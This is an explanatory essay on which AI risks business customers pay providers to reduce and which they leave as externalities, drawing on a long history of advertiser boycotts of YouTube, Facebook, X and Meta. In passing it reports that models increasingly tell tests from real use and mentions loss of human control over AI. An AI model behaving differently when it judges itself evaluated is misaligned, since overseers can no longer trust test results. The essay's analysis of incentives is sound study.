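# Which AI Risks Commercial Customers Pay to Reduce, and Which They Ignore

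## Why does it matter who bears the harm?

Much of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry's business comes from selling to other companies. Providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop AI models and sell access to business customers, or buyers. Buyers use the models in their own offices or products, for example to answer customers' questions, write software or summarise contracts. They have some influence over how safe the models are, because they can pay more for a safer one, leave a provider whose model embarrasses them, or demand protections in the contract. Safety that buyers do not pay for has to come from laws and courts, or from providers who spend the money without getting it back.

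Some providers say that pressure from buyers already does a lot to make AI safer, because businesses want AI they can trust. Whether they are right depends largely on who would be harmed. A bank has a strong reason to pay for a chatbot that quotes the correct interest rate. It has much less reason to pay for a model that refuses to help a stranger plan a biological attack, even though the attack would be far worse than a wrong rate.

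### The claim that safety sells

Anthropic has argued for years that safety is good for business. In an interview at Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026), a student asked its president, Daniela Amodei, how the company handles the tension between safety and revenue. She replied that the two conflict less than people expect, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, which dislike risk and don't want Claude, the company's model, to make up more facts. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," she said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, told a Washington conference in June 2024 that Anthropic worked to make its models safe, secure and reliable and did not see this "as being in conflict with having the best model", the trade publication CIO Dive reported. Fortune's profile *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits the focus on safety with helping the company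 win over big business.

Daniela Amodei uses "safety" in a broad and a narrow sense in the same interview. She first defines it with a long list of concerns, ranging from chemical and biological weapons and cyber warfare to child safety and election integrity. When she later explains why safety is good for business, her examples are invented facts, harmful answers and unpredictable behaviour, all of which a buyer would notice and resent. Her evidence that businesses want safety comes almost entirely from this much shorter list.

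She added, however, that safety and business were fully aligned only "until pretty recently". Models now improve so fast, she said, that Anthropic sometimes needs more time to understand the risks than its customers want to give it. The company had just withheld a powerful model, of a class it calls Mythos, from general release because of what it could do in cyberattacks. She said customers believed in cyber defence but wanted the model anyway. According to Fortune (2026), her brother told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic faces "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work makes this harder to bear. Time's *Inside Anthropic* also reports that he worried, while working at OpenAI, that market incentives could undermine safety.

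So the people who make the claim qualify it. Whether safety sells depends on the danger, so it is more useful to ask which dangers a buyer would pay to reduce.

### From the provider to the third party

Harm from an AI model can fall on the provider that trains it, the business customer that builds it into a product or process, or the end user who types the question. It can also fall on third parties, who neither sold nor bought the system and may never have heard of it.

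Harm from AI can fall on the provider, the business customer, the end user or a third party. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code, and the company warned investors that misbehaving models could introduce vulnerabilities into its own systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). For business customers, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes attackers who stole or misappropriated the login credentials of companies that use its models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives unsafe medical advice as an example of harm to end users. Its example for third parties, who take no part in any sale, is sexual imagery of a real person made without that person's consent.

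Losses can pass back up this chain. A patient who falls ill after following advice from a clinic's chatbot may sue the clinic, and the clinic may then drop the provider. The prospect of losing that revenue gives the provider a reason to prevent such injuries. The person in the fake picture has no contract to cancel, so that person alone bears the loss unless a court, a regulator or news coverage makes the companies bear some of it.

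Economists call such a harm an externality. It falls on people outside the transaction, so the price leaves it out. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, illustrate this with cars in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger not only the people in the car but also pedestrians, who had no say in which car the driver bought. Their AI example is software that courts use to judge the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. If the software is biased, it harms defendants far more than the institution that bought it.

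The same split appears in how companies write about risk. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public contains 69,800 words on what could go wrong. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the prospectus covers what AI could cost shareholders but omits the harm it could do to everyone else, such as the person in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. This criticism is a little unfair, since a prospectus exists to warn investors, but purchasing departments weigh risks in much the same way. Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects because it is a public benefit corporation, according to the first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its status does not impose that duty on its customers.

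### When a buyer will pay

Askell and colleagues begin with the standard economic literature on product safety, which holds that markets can give companies a reason to make safe products. If a company and its customers both know how safe its product is, and the customers prefer safer products, then customers will refuse a dangerous product or pay less for it, and the company's reputation will suffer. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for a long time will invest in safety out of self-interest alone. If information were perfect and markets worked well, it would invest as much as society would want.

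Each "suppose" can fail. A priced risk is one that changes what buyers pay, which provider they choose or what terms they demand, and for a buyer who cares only about money, a risk needs to meet roughly five conditions to become one:

- The loss falls on the buyer.
- The buyer can tell a safer product from a less safe one.
- Someone can trace the failure to its source.
- The failure may well happen within the period the buyer plans for.
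- The benefit of paying does not go equally to those who did not pay.

When the loss falls on someone else, it is an externality, and providers sometimes acknowledge this. Microsoft, for example, sold facial recognition technology and called for its regulation. Askell and colleagues explain that a seller might want regulation because safeguards, which block, detect or limit harmful use of a system, cost money to develop. If nobody can hold the company liable for misuse, it may never earn that money back.

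Buyers can also fail to pay for their own protection when they cannot judge a product's quality. Airline passengers cannot inspect aviation software, and Askell and colleagues expect most buyers of AI to be in the same position. Bengio and colleagues note that providers keep private much of what they know about safety problems found during development and results on internal tests. Published test scores can miss differences in reliability. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The warm models made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often, including endorsing conspiracy theories and giving the unsafe medical advice mentioned above, yet they scored about as well as the more reliable models on standard benchmarks. A buyer comparing those scores would have seen no reason to pay more for the more reliable model, so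 a provider that had spent money on reliability could not have charged extra for it.

Buyers can check for some risks more easily than others. A bank can run a chatbot on a thousand old customer questions and count the wrong answers, but it can't sensibly test whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues point out that even specialists may have to prompt a model into dangerous tasks to find out, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Buyers can learn about small, frequent errors by waiting to see which products fail, but Askell and colleagues observe that this is a poor way to learn about catastrophic or irreversible failures.

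A buyer can punish a failure only if it can trace that failure to someone. With AI, responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built the application, the company that deployed it or the person who used it, and outsiders rarely have the records to decide. Some harms have no single source. Askell and colleagues give the example of people losing trust in what they read online. Many systems contribute slightly to this, and each of the many people affected loses a little. This is a diffuse risk, meaning that its harm is spread so thinly, or is so hard to trace, that no single buyer has reason to act on it.

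Buyers may neglect a harm that they will eventually bear themselves if it takes years to appear. One of Chakravorti's cases is a Polish doctor whose skills eroded through over-reliance on an algorithm. A hospital full of such doctors would itself suffer serious harm, but the loss builds up over years, while the software saves money this year.

Another problem is free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. If one company pays its provider extra to guard against AI-assisted biological attacks, its competitors get the same protection without paying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies two ways that providers are also tempted to free-ride on each other. Safety research has large upfront costs, and much of its benefit goes to rivals. The industry also shares one reputation, so an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear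 plant, would damage careful and careless companies alike. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same logic in Anthropic's prospectus. By his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but will slow the development of the most advanced models only if the rest of the industry does too.

Competition makes all this worse, at least in theory. If coming first is worth a lot, a company that cuts its safety testing gains ground, and its rivals have reason to cut theirs. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also hurry to market, have not kept cutting safety to beat each other. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market forces together, rather than customers alone, have made drug companies bear the cost of unsafe products.

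The evidence that AI companies behave as the theory predicts is only suggestive. When the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out, direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and the report relied on evidence from other industries, such as early airlines with thin margins that sometimes cut corners on safety. The theory also doesn't imply that incentives are distorted throughout the market. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds far less sign of distorted incentives for product accidents and for frequent, small losses than for catastrophes. People at these companies may also care about strangers for reasons other than profit. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies as purely profit-driven can help make them so.

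### An invented example

Some arithmetic shows how far a buyer's interest and society's can drift apart. Every number in it is invented.

Suppose a firm has $1 billion of equity, which is what its owners would have left after paying its debts. Its customer-service chatbot has a 2% chance each year of making an error that costs the firm $5 million. The expected loss is 2% of $5 million, or $100,000 a year, so the firm should be willing to pay up to $50,000 a year for a safeguard that halves the chance.

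The model behind the chatbot also has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $10 million a year, so halving the chance is worth $5 million a year to society. But the firm's owners can lose no more than the $1 billion they have in it, however large the damage. Their expected loss is therefore at most $10,000 a year, and halving the chance is worth at most $5,000 a year to them.

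| Safeguard | Worth to society, per year | Worth to the firm, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the chatbot error | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Halves the chance of the catastrophe | $5 million | At most $5,000 |

The catastrophe safeguard benefits society a hundred times as much as the chatbot safeguard, but the firm would pay a tenth as much for it.

Even $5,000 is a high estimate of what a firm would pay, because it is based on assuming that the catastrophe would wipe the firm out and that the safeguard depends on that firm's payment. Suppose a thousand identical firms buy the same model. If each paid $5,000, they would raise $5 million, which is what the safeguard is worth to society. But each firm gets the protection whether or not it contributes, so each does best by letting the other 999 pay, and if they all do this, they raise nothing.

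Some people would put the probability of catastrophe far higher than 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 10,000 the firm would value the two safeguards equally, and at 1 in 1,000 it would pay up to $500,000 to halve the chance of catastrophe. Convincing buyers that the danger is real could therefore bring in some money. But free-riding would persist at any probability. The safeguard would still be worth a thousand times as much to society as to the firm, because the damage is a thousand times the firm's equity.

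Askell and colleagues likewise argue that a company may give the worst outcomes too little weight if its costs stop at its ability to pay. This applies to providers as well as buyers, and to companies far larger than the one in the example. A catastrophic risk is a small chance of harm so large that no company could pay for it, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the loss of human control over AI systems. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A firm's owners and managers would have to live through a catastrophe too, and they may care about that a good deal, but it isn't a loss that appears in the firm's accounts.

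### Five kinds of risk

The conditions yield a prediction for each of five kinds of risk.

| Kind of risk | Example | Who bears most of the harm | What buyers should do, if the reasoning is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational | A shop's chatbot insults a customer, and the exchange spreads online | The buyer, quickly and in public | Pay to prevent it |
| Reliability | A model invents a clause in a contract summary | The buyer and its end users | Pay, as far as their own trials reveal the errors |
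| Security | A thief uses an employee's stolen login | The buyer first, then anyone the thief attacks next | Pay to protect their own data, and much less to protect strangers |
| Diffuse | People lose trust in what they read online | Nearly everyone, a little each | Ignore it |
| Catastrophic | AI helps someone carry out a biological attack | Society at large | Ignore it, unless the same safeguard also protects them from something else |

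A risk can move from one row to another. Fake sexual images harm third parties, and a company that buys an image generator for its marketing department has no financial stake in preventing that harm. If newspapers start naming the generator's corporate customers, the company quickly gains a financial stake because the images now threaten its reputation, even though the harm to the victims has not changed.

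In the Stanford interview, Daniela Amodei uses social media as a cautionary example. She says its founders set out to grow quickly and did not think through what could go wrong. Those companies had business customers too, the advertisers, who had good reason to fear embarrassment and a lot of money they could withhold.

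## What did advertisers make social media platforms clean up?

Social media is mostly free to use because advertisers pay for it. Advertisers care about brand safety, which means keeping their ads away from content that could embarrass them. If a platform fails to do this, advertisers can move their spending elsewhere, as many did in 2017.

### From an advertisement to a new rule

Few advertisers choose the page or video on which their advertisement runs. The Times (2017) explained the usual system, called programmatic advertising. When someone opens a web page, software sends their browsing history to an auction, where advertising agencies bid almost instantly to show them an advertisement. A carmaker bids more for someone who has been looking at cars. Part of the money can go to the owner of the page, so if the car shopper is watching a jihadist video, the carmaker may unknowingly pay whoever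 posted it.

The carmaker has little reason to act until a journalist or campaigner publishes a picture of its advertisement beside the video. The carmaker then pauses its spending, and other brands check where their own advertisements have been running. The platform spends money on moderation only if enough brands leave, changing its rules or tools to win them back.

Often too few advertisers change how they buy. The Times recalled that two years earlier a newspaper had found advertisements for Asda, Marks & Spencer, British Gas and other British brands on websites devoted to child abuse, incest and racism. The brands said they were horrified and removed their advertisements from those sites, but they and others kept buying in the same way. Worldwide spending on digital advertising nearly doubled between 2012 and 2016, from about $100 billion.

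### The YouTube boycott of 2017

On 9 February 2017 The Times reported on its front page that big brands were advertising beside extremist material. A Mercedes-Benz advertisement ran on a YouTube video that showed the Islamic State flag and played a song praising jihad. An advertisement for Marie Curie, a hospice charity, ran on a video promoting Combat 18, a violent neo-Nazi group, in which an armed man stood in front of a burning swastika. A Sony advertisement ran on an antisemitic video.

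Advertisers generally paid $5 to $8 per thousand clicks or views, and the person who posted the video received 55% of that, or $2.75 to $4.40. Google, which owns YouTube, had to approve anyone who wanted to earn this money, and it appeared to have approved supporters of extremist groups. When the newspaper showed Google the videos, Google took some of them down and promised to review the rest.

At first only a few brands reacted. Jaguar Land Rover and Sandals Resorts stopped all their digital advertising, according to MediaPost's *Major Brands Decide To Not Fund Jihad*, but the carmaker soon resumed with new safeguards. The wider boycott began five weeks later, when The Guardian learned that its advertisements had run beside extremist videos. Its chief revenue officer, Hamish Nicklin, said it acted quickly because he knew The Times was going to feature the brand on its front page "for all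 the wrong reasons", according to Neowin's *Google loses over 250 YouTube advertisers due to misplaced ads*. The British government also withdrew its advertisements, and the advertising group Havas pulled those of its British clients, the Bangkok Post reported.

Within a week the boycott had spread to the United States. Verizon and AT&T, the country's third- and fourth-largest advertisers, joined it, and AT&T said it would stay away "until Google can ensure this won't happen again". MarTech's *Major US brands now pulling ads from YouTube & Google* reported that more than 250 organisations had already withdrawn. Rath's *Analysts Predict the YouTube Advertiser Boycott Will Cost Google $750 Million* reported that five of the top 20 American advertisers had frozen spending with Google.

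Most of the advertisers pulled their ads only from places where the ads might embarrass them. AT&T and Verizon kept advertising beside Google's search results, which brought in most of Google's advertising revenue. MarTech's *Timeline* records that General Motors limited its YouTube ads to the home page, while Walmart and Johnson & Johnson kept buying ads on a premium selection of popular channels.

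The money at stake was modest by Google's standards. *Why the YouTube Ad Boycott Could Cost Google $750 Million* (Ingram, 2017) reported an estimate by the brokerage Nomura Instinet that YouTube could lose up to 7.5% of its expected $10.2 billion in revenue that year. That would have been just under 1% of the $79.4 billion that IOL reported Google had earned from advertising in 2016. Another firm, RBC Capital Markets, expected the effect to be minimal. Google did not report YouTube's revenue separately, so outsiders could not check these forecasts.

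The offending videos were rarer still. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that flagged videos accounted for a thousandth of one percent of advertisers' impressions, or one in 100,000, according to AdNews' *How YouTube is strengthening brand safety controls*. If the figure is right, very little of the brands' advertising had reached extremists, and they were responding to the chance of appearing in the next newspaper story. Google still took the threat seriously.

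### What YouTube changed

Some of YouTube's changes moved advertisements away from offensive videos, and others removed the videos. Only removing them protects viewers or anyone an extremist might attack.

The first changes were mostly to where advertisements ran. On 21 March, in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, Schindler (2017) apologised and announced default settings that would keep advertisements off potentially objectionable content unless a brand chose otherwise. Brands would be able to exclude particular sites and channels from all their campaigns at once and get complaints resolved within a few hours. Google would also remove advertising from more content that attacked people for their race, religion or gender. In April YouTube stopped placing advertisements on channels with fewer than 10,000 lifetime views, so that it had enough information to judge a channel before paying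 it.

In June Google went further and said it would put videos with inflammatory religious or supremacist content behind a warning, without advertisements or comments, even if they broke none of YouTube's rules. YouTube was also training classifiers, programs that sort content automatically, to find violent extremist videos. In December, *Expanding our work against abuse of our platform*, by Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, reported that YouTube had removed more than 150,000 violent extremist videos since June and that its software had flagged 98% of those it was now removing. Wojcicki also set a goal of having more than 10,000 people across Google working on content that might break its rules, and said the company was training classifiers on hate speech and child safety. Axios' *Google plans to have 10,000 human content reviewers in 2018* (2017) noted that the announcement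 followed a second boycott that year, over advertisements beside inappropriate videos of children.

Advertisers were probably only partly responsible for the removals. British members of parliament had criticised YouTube over extremism the previous August, before The Times published anything, and the British government was pressing Google both as a government and as a customer. Advertisers' influence on the rules about who could earn money is much clearer.

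YouTube tightened those rules again in January 2018, requiring a channel to have 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year to carry advertisements. Google (2018) told advertisers that its staff would review every channel in its premium selection by hand and that brands could choose among three levels of caution. It was also starting to let outside firms report on where advertisements ran. The channels that still qualified accounted for more than 95% of YouTube's reach for advertisers, so advertisers lost little reach.

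The precautions did not end the problem. In April 2018 Fortune (2018) reported that brands' advertisements had again run on extremist videos.

### Lawful channels that lost their income

Creators called the aftermath the "Adpocalypse". David Pakman, who hosts a progressive news programme, said his advertising income fell by 99%, and by May 2017 he had recovered only a third of the loss, according to Tubefilter (2017). A channel that reviewed guns and several about professional wrestling also lost revenue. All these subjects are lawful, but a cautious brand may prefer to avoid them.

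The January 2018 threshold affected many small channels regardless of subject. YouTube (2018) said that 99% of these channels had made less than $100 in the previous year, so most lost little money. But *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) found that creators who no longer qualified then published fewer and worse videos than those who still qualified.

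*Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (Dunna, Keith and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence on YouTube's mistakes. The audit followed about 310,000 videos from July to September 2020, checking at least every two hours whether each still carried advertisements. The researchers deliberately included many controversial channels. Only about 0.5% of the videos lost their advertisements after publication, but YouTube later restored them to more than a quarter of those, which suggests that its software often made the wrong decision.

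YouTube restored advertisements to 20% of the affected videos from channels with fewer than 100,000 subscribers, compared with 41% from channels with more than a million. The typical wait was 228 hours for the small channels and 113 hours for the large ones. When a video lost advertising, growth in the channel's views also fell by an estimated 12 percentage points on average.

Some creators suspected that YouTube penalized videos about particular subjects. Tubefilter's *Nerd City Calls On YouTube For More Demonetization Transparency Amid New Study* (2019) reported that the commentary channel Nerd City and two other creators spent four months in 2019 testing whether words related to LGBTQ people in a video's title made it lose advertising. Dunna and colleagues found that 0.51% of videos with such words in their captions lost advertisements after publication, which is hardly above the average.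 But 13% of all the videos in the audit never carried advertisements while the researchers were watching, and the 0.51% would not reflect any bias in those earlier decisions.

Creators could also take their work elsewhere. *YouTube "Adpocalypse"* (Andres, Rossi and Tremblay, 2023) studied more than 11,000 video creators on Patreon, a site where fans, rather than advertisers, pay creators by subscription. It compared creators who also used YouTube with those who did not, before and after December 2017. The YouTube users gained about 13% more paying subscribers than the comparison group and posted about 7% more material for subscribers only. Their average post was no more toxic than before, according to software that scored post titles, but there were more posts, so the total toxicity on Patreon rose by about 9%. Advertisers had no reason to object, because their advertisements did not run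 on Patreon.

### The advertisers' common list

Brands had been making their demands one at a time. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), which brought large advertisers, agencies and platforms together to agree on common definitions. GARM, which closed in 2024, published a list of eleven kinds of content:

- adult content
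- arms and ammunition
- crime and human rights violations
- death, injury and military conflict
- online piracy
- hate speech
- obscenity and profanity
- drugs, tobacco and alcohol
- spam and malware
- terrorism
- debated sensitive social issues

In 2022 it added misinformation. For each kind, the list set a floor, and no advertisement was supposed to support content below it. Content above the floor was rated high, medium or low risk so that each brand could choose how cautious to be. A video glorifying a terrorist attack fell below the floor, while an educational programme about terrorism counted as low risk. That distinction could spare some lawful material that cruder filters had caught.

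Many of these categories overlap with real harms, but brand safety is not the same as public safety. *Content Moderation and Advertising in Social Media Platforms* (Madio and Quinn, 2024) reports that DoubleVerify, a firm that checks where advertisements run, has offered to watch for content about air crashes, car crashes and natural disasters. An airline would rather not advertise beside a news report about a plane crash, even though the report harms nobody.

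GARM's list also left out harms other than content near advertisements. It had no category for features that keep teenagers scrolling past midnight, for the collection of personal data or for abuse in private messages, so a platform could satisfy the list without fixing any of these.

A platform could even satisfy the list without removing the listed content. Search Engine Land's *5 ways Google and YouTube advertisers can protect their brands* describes YouTube advertising as 99% effective at meeting GARM's standards. That figure measures how well YouTube keeps ads away from hate speech, so it would stay the same if hate speech on the site doubled and ads still avoided it.

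### When cleaning up pays

Offensive content can also attract users, so a platform that removes it may lose users and have less to sell to advertisers. Tumblr, a blogging site, banned pornography in late 2018 to keep advertisements away from unsuitable content. It lost nearly 30% of its traffic and, according to Madio and Quinn, almost 99% of its market value. The traffic figure is better evidence of the ban's effect, because Yahoo had written off more than half of what it paid for Tumblr well before the ban.

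Madio and Quinn built a mathematical model of this conflict. It describes a single platform that is free to users, sells advertising and hosts some "unsafe" content, which is distasteful but not clearly illegal. The platform chooses its advertising price, *p*, and the share of unsafe content it removes, *m*, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (all). In the version the economists solve in full, the three parties get:

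- **Each user:** *u* + *ϕ*(1 − *m*) − *γa*
- **Each advertiser:** *rn* − *λ*(1 − *m*) − *p*
- **The platform:** *ap* − *cm*²/2

A user gets *u* from the safe content and *ϕ* from the unsafe content (*ϕ* is negative for users who dislike it), and loses *γ* for each of the *a* advertisements. An advertiser earns *r* from each of the *n* users, but loses up to *λ* in reputation because of the unsafe content. The platform collects *p* from each advertiser and pays for moderation, which becomes more expensive as *c* rises. Users and advertisers join only if they do better on the platform than elsewhere.

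The platform removes nothing if *λ*, the damage that unsafe content does to an advertiser's reputation, is no greater than *ϕr*, which reflects the audience the advertiser would lose if the platform removed that content. If users enjoy the content enough, the advertiser is better off when it stays, despite the damage to its reputation. If users dislike the content, *ϕ* is negative and the platform always removes some.

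Above that point, the effect of advertisers' fear depends on the cost of moderation. The table shows the results of the economists' formula for the values in their own illustrations, where users mildly enjoy unsafe content (*u* = *r* = 0.9, *γ* = 0.5, *ϕ* = 0.05).

| Advertisers' reputational loss (*λ*) | Share removed if moderation is cheap (*c* = 0.2) | Share removed if moderation is expensive (*c* = 0.5) |
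|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 18% | 7% |
| 0.45 | 39% | 13% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 5% |

When moderation is cheap, a platform cleans up more as advertisers become more worried about offensive content. When moderation is expensive, this is true only up to a point, because very worried advertisers are so hard to win over that the platform cuts its ad prices and stops trying to clean up for them. By this reasoning, the classifiers were very important to the boycott's results because they made it cheaper for YouTube to find offensive videos.

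Madio and Quinn then compare the platform's choice with the one that would be best for the platform, advertisers and users combined. The platform removes too much when users hardly care about the content but advertisers have a lot to lose, which may be what happened to Pakman's news programme. It can remove too little when users strongly dislike the content, partly because a cleaner platform attracts more advertisements, which annoy users. It can also remove too little when users enjoy the content and advertisers have only a modest amount to lose, at least if the comparison doesn't count that enjoyment.

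Stricter moderation imposed by law would not necessarily please users, because it too would bring more advertisements. With the values in the table, it would attract users only if their dislike of unsafe content were more than about a fifth as large as advertisers' loss from it. Stronger competition for users doesn't solve the problem either, because in the model it generally leads to laxer moderation.

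The model makes strong simplifications, such as assuming that all advertisers fear embarrassment equally. Its measure of welfare also leaves out third parties. If an extremist video persuades a viewer to attack a stranger, the measure excludes the harm to the stranger, who is neither a user nor an advertiser. A platform could therefore remove the right amount of content by this measure and still remove far too little to protect third parties.

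### Advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, so an AI developer now has advertisers to please as well. When it announced the plan that January, OpenAI said it would not show advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, or to users it knew or predicted were under 18.

Like YouTube's safer default settings, these rules move the advertisement. If someone tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, the rules keep a shoe company's advertisement out of the conversation, but they don't affect whether ChatGPT gives a good answer. A terrible answer could still embarrass OpenAI, but it would be much less of a risk to the shoe company.

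OpenAI's later changes for advertisers have concerned data. Under a privacy policy updated on 30 April 2026, OpenAI receives purchase data from advertisers to measure whether their advertisements work, according to The Keyword (2026). It also shares limited identifiers, such as device identifiers, with marketing partners, though a spokesperson said it does not share conversations with advertisers. Advertisers wanted much the same from YouTube in 2017. At the height of the boycott, AdExchanger quoted a reporter who thought advertisers "really want" better tracking of who saw their advertisements and how people responded.

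Advertisers may gain more influence over OpenAI. The Keyword cites reports that the company hopes for about $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, though OpenAI has not confirmed these figures. A journalist could start conversations with ChatGPT and publish a picture of any advertisement that appears beside a disturbing reply, embarrassing the brand much as The Times did with advertisements on YouTube. Brands might then pause their spending until OpenAI made such replies rarer, but OpenAI could also win them back by extending its list of topics that carry no advertisements, which would probably be cheaper. An advertiser has little reason to ask what ChatGPT would tell someone planning a biological attack, as long as its advertisement does not appear beside the answer.

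## Where did advertiser pressure stop working?

In 2017 YouTube changed its rules in response to a boycott that threatened less than 1% of Google's advertising revenue. Later boycotts of other platforms attracted more companies or cost more money, but achieved less. More than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook in July 2020, and its revenue went up. Advertisers left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and he insulted them and later sued some. In January 2025 Facebook's owner, Meta, openly loosened its moderation, and by that autumn its advertising revenue was a quarter higher than a year before.

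### Facebook, July 2020

After civil rights groups and internet safety campaigners failed to persuade Facebook to change its policies, they appealed to its advertisers. Their campaign, Stop Hate for Profit, urged companies not to buy advertisements on Facebook that July, in protest at how the platform handled hate speech and misinformation. The campaigners' demand of Facebook was harder to meet than the one brands had made of YouTube, because they objected to the posts themselves, whereas YouTube could satisfy a carmaker by moving its advertisement to a different video.

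More than 1,000 advertisers publicly joined the Facebook boycott and others quietly cut back, according to The New York Times' *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers. Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020) reports that Facebook's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that the 100 largest had supplied about 16% of the previous quarter's revenue. Search Engine Land's *Did the Facebook Ads boycott actually work?* gives an outside estimate of 6%. Facebook had an incentive to understate its dependence on big brands, so its higher figure is probably the safer one to use.

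According to data reported in *These big companies have cut the most daily ad dollars* (Abril, 2020), Microsoft made the largest cut to Facebook advertising in the first three weeks. It had been spending an average of $166,000 a day on American advertisements. Facebook was taking in about $205 million a day at the time, so losing Microsoft's spending cost it less than 0.1% of its revenue.

The New York Times also published an estimate that Facebook's 100 biggest advertisers together spent $221.4 million from 1 to 29 July, 12% less than the top 100 a year earlier. If such companies supplied 16% of Facebook's revenue, a cut of that size would reduce a month's revenue by about 2%. Even if all 100 had stopped advertising for July, Facebook would have lost only about 5% of its revenue for the quarter.

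Facebook's revenue rose from $18.7 billion in the second quarter to $21.5 billion in the third, 22% more than a year earlier. Growth in the first three weeks of July had been only 10%, and Deccan Herald reported that Facebook expected the same for the whole quarter, so the boycott may have slowed growth a little in July. The pandemic was also pushing a lot of shopping online that year, which makes it impossible to calculate the boycott's exact effect from these totals, but it was clearly small. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, reportedly told employees in July that the advertisers would be back "soon enough".

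Facebook did tighten its rules over the next few months, banning posts that deny or distort the Holocaust, posts that promote Jewish stereotypes and photographs of people in blackface, according to Fortune (2020). The boycott might have hurt Facebook's reputation more than its income, according to The New York Times. That embarrassment may have contributed to the bans, but the main evidence that it did is that the bans came after the boycott.

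### Twitter under a new owner

Advertisers left Twitter, which Musk renamed X. *Digital Platform Safety and the Problem of Variable Costs* (O'Grady and Scott Morton, 2025) reports that Musk cut thousands of jobs, including those of 75% of the content moderators. He relied instead on "community notes", corrections that users write for each other's posts.

Within a year X had lost about half of its advertising revenue. MediaPost's *X Reportedly Has First Major Revenue Hike Under Musk* reports that spending in X's ten largest advertising categories had fallen by an average of 71%, and its advertising rates by 78%. After Musk endorsed an antisemitic post in November 2023, companies including Apple, Disney and IBM suspended their advertising. Later that month he swore at advertisers from the stage of a New York Times conference.

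SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns X, disclosed in its prospectus that X's advertising revenue fell by another $595 million in 2024 because of a "loss of advertising partners", according to Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public*. Techdirt's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Shows Elon’s Twitter ‘Business Genius’ Was A Fantasy* puts the 2025 recovery at only $116 million. Engadget's *We just got our first real look* reports that X sold $367 million of advertising in the latest quarter, April to June 2026, down from $426 million a year earlier and $1.08 billion in the same months of 2022.

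X's advertising chief said in January 2026 that 97 of its top 100 advertisers had returned, some of them spending more than before Musk arrived. That may be true, but X's advertising revenue has fallen by two-thirds since 2022, so many advertisers must be spending very little.

A large brand could still win a commitment from X for itself. X sued a group of advertisers in 2024 for withdrawing their advertising and dropped the consumer goods company Unilever from the case that October. Unilever then said X had "committed to meeting our responsibility standards", according to The Star's *Musk's X reaches deal to drop Twitch from lawsuit over ad spending* (2025). The standards concerned the safety and performance of Unilever's own brands on the platform, and X did not promise to rehire its moderators.

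Musk meanwhile looked for other income. Fortune (2025) reported that X earned $91 million from subscriptions and data licensing in February 2025, 30% more than a year earlier, while its advertising revenue grew by 4%. Musk had predicted 69 million subscribers to one of X's paid services by 2025, but Techdirt puts the total at about 6.3 million in March 2026.

Musk could absorb the loss because he had other businesses. X's advertising brought in roughly 5% of SpaceX's revenue between April and June 2026. SpaceX's total revenue reached $14.6 billion the next quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*), so advertising's share has probably fallen further. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, about ten times what all of X's advertisers pay.

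### Meta in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers, starting in the United States, and would drop some of its restrictions on posts about subjects such as immigration and gender. Zuckerberg admitted that there would be more "bad stuff" on the platforms. According to O'Grady and Scott Morton, he also suggested that people who left over the change would be "virtue signaling".

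Advertisers kept buying from Meta. PPC Land reported that Meta's advertising revenue for July to September 2025 was $50.08 billion, up 26% on the year before. Meta showed 14% more ads and charged 10% more for each. The price rise is the stronger evidence, because Meta might have had to offer discounts, as X did, if the change had made its platforms much less attractive to brands.

| Event | Quarterly revenue before | Quarterly revenue after |
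|---|---|---|
| Facebook boycott, July 2020 | $18.7 billion in all, April–June 2020 | $21.5 billion in all, July–September 2020 |
| Musk buys Twitter, October 2022 | $1.08 billion from advertising, April–June 2022 | $367 million from advertising, April–June 2026 |
| Meta loosens moderation, January 2025 | About $40 billion from advertising, July–September 2024 | $50.1 billion from advertising, July–September 2025 |

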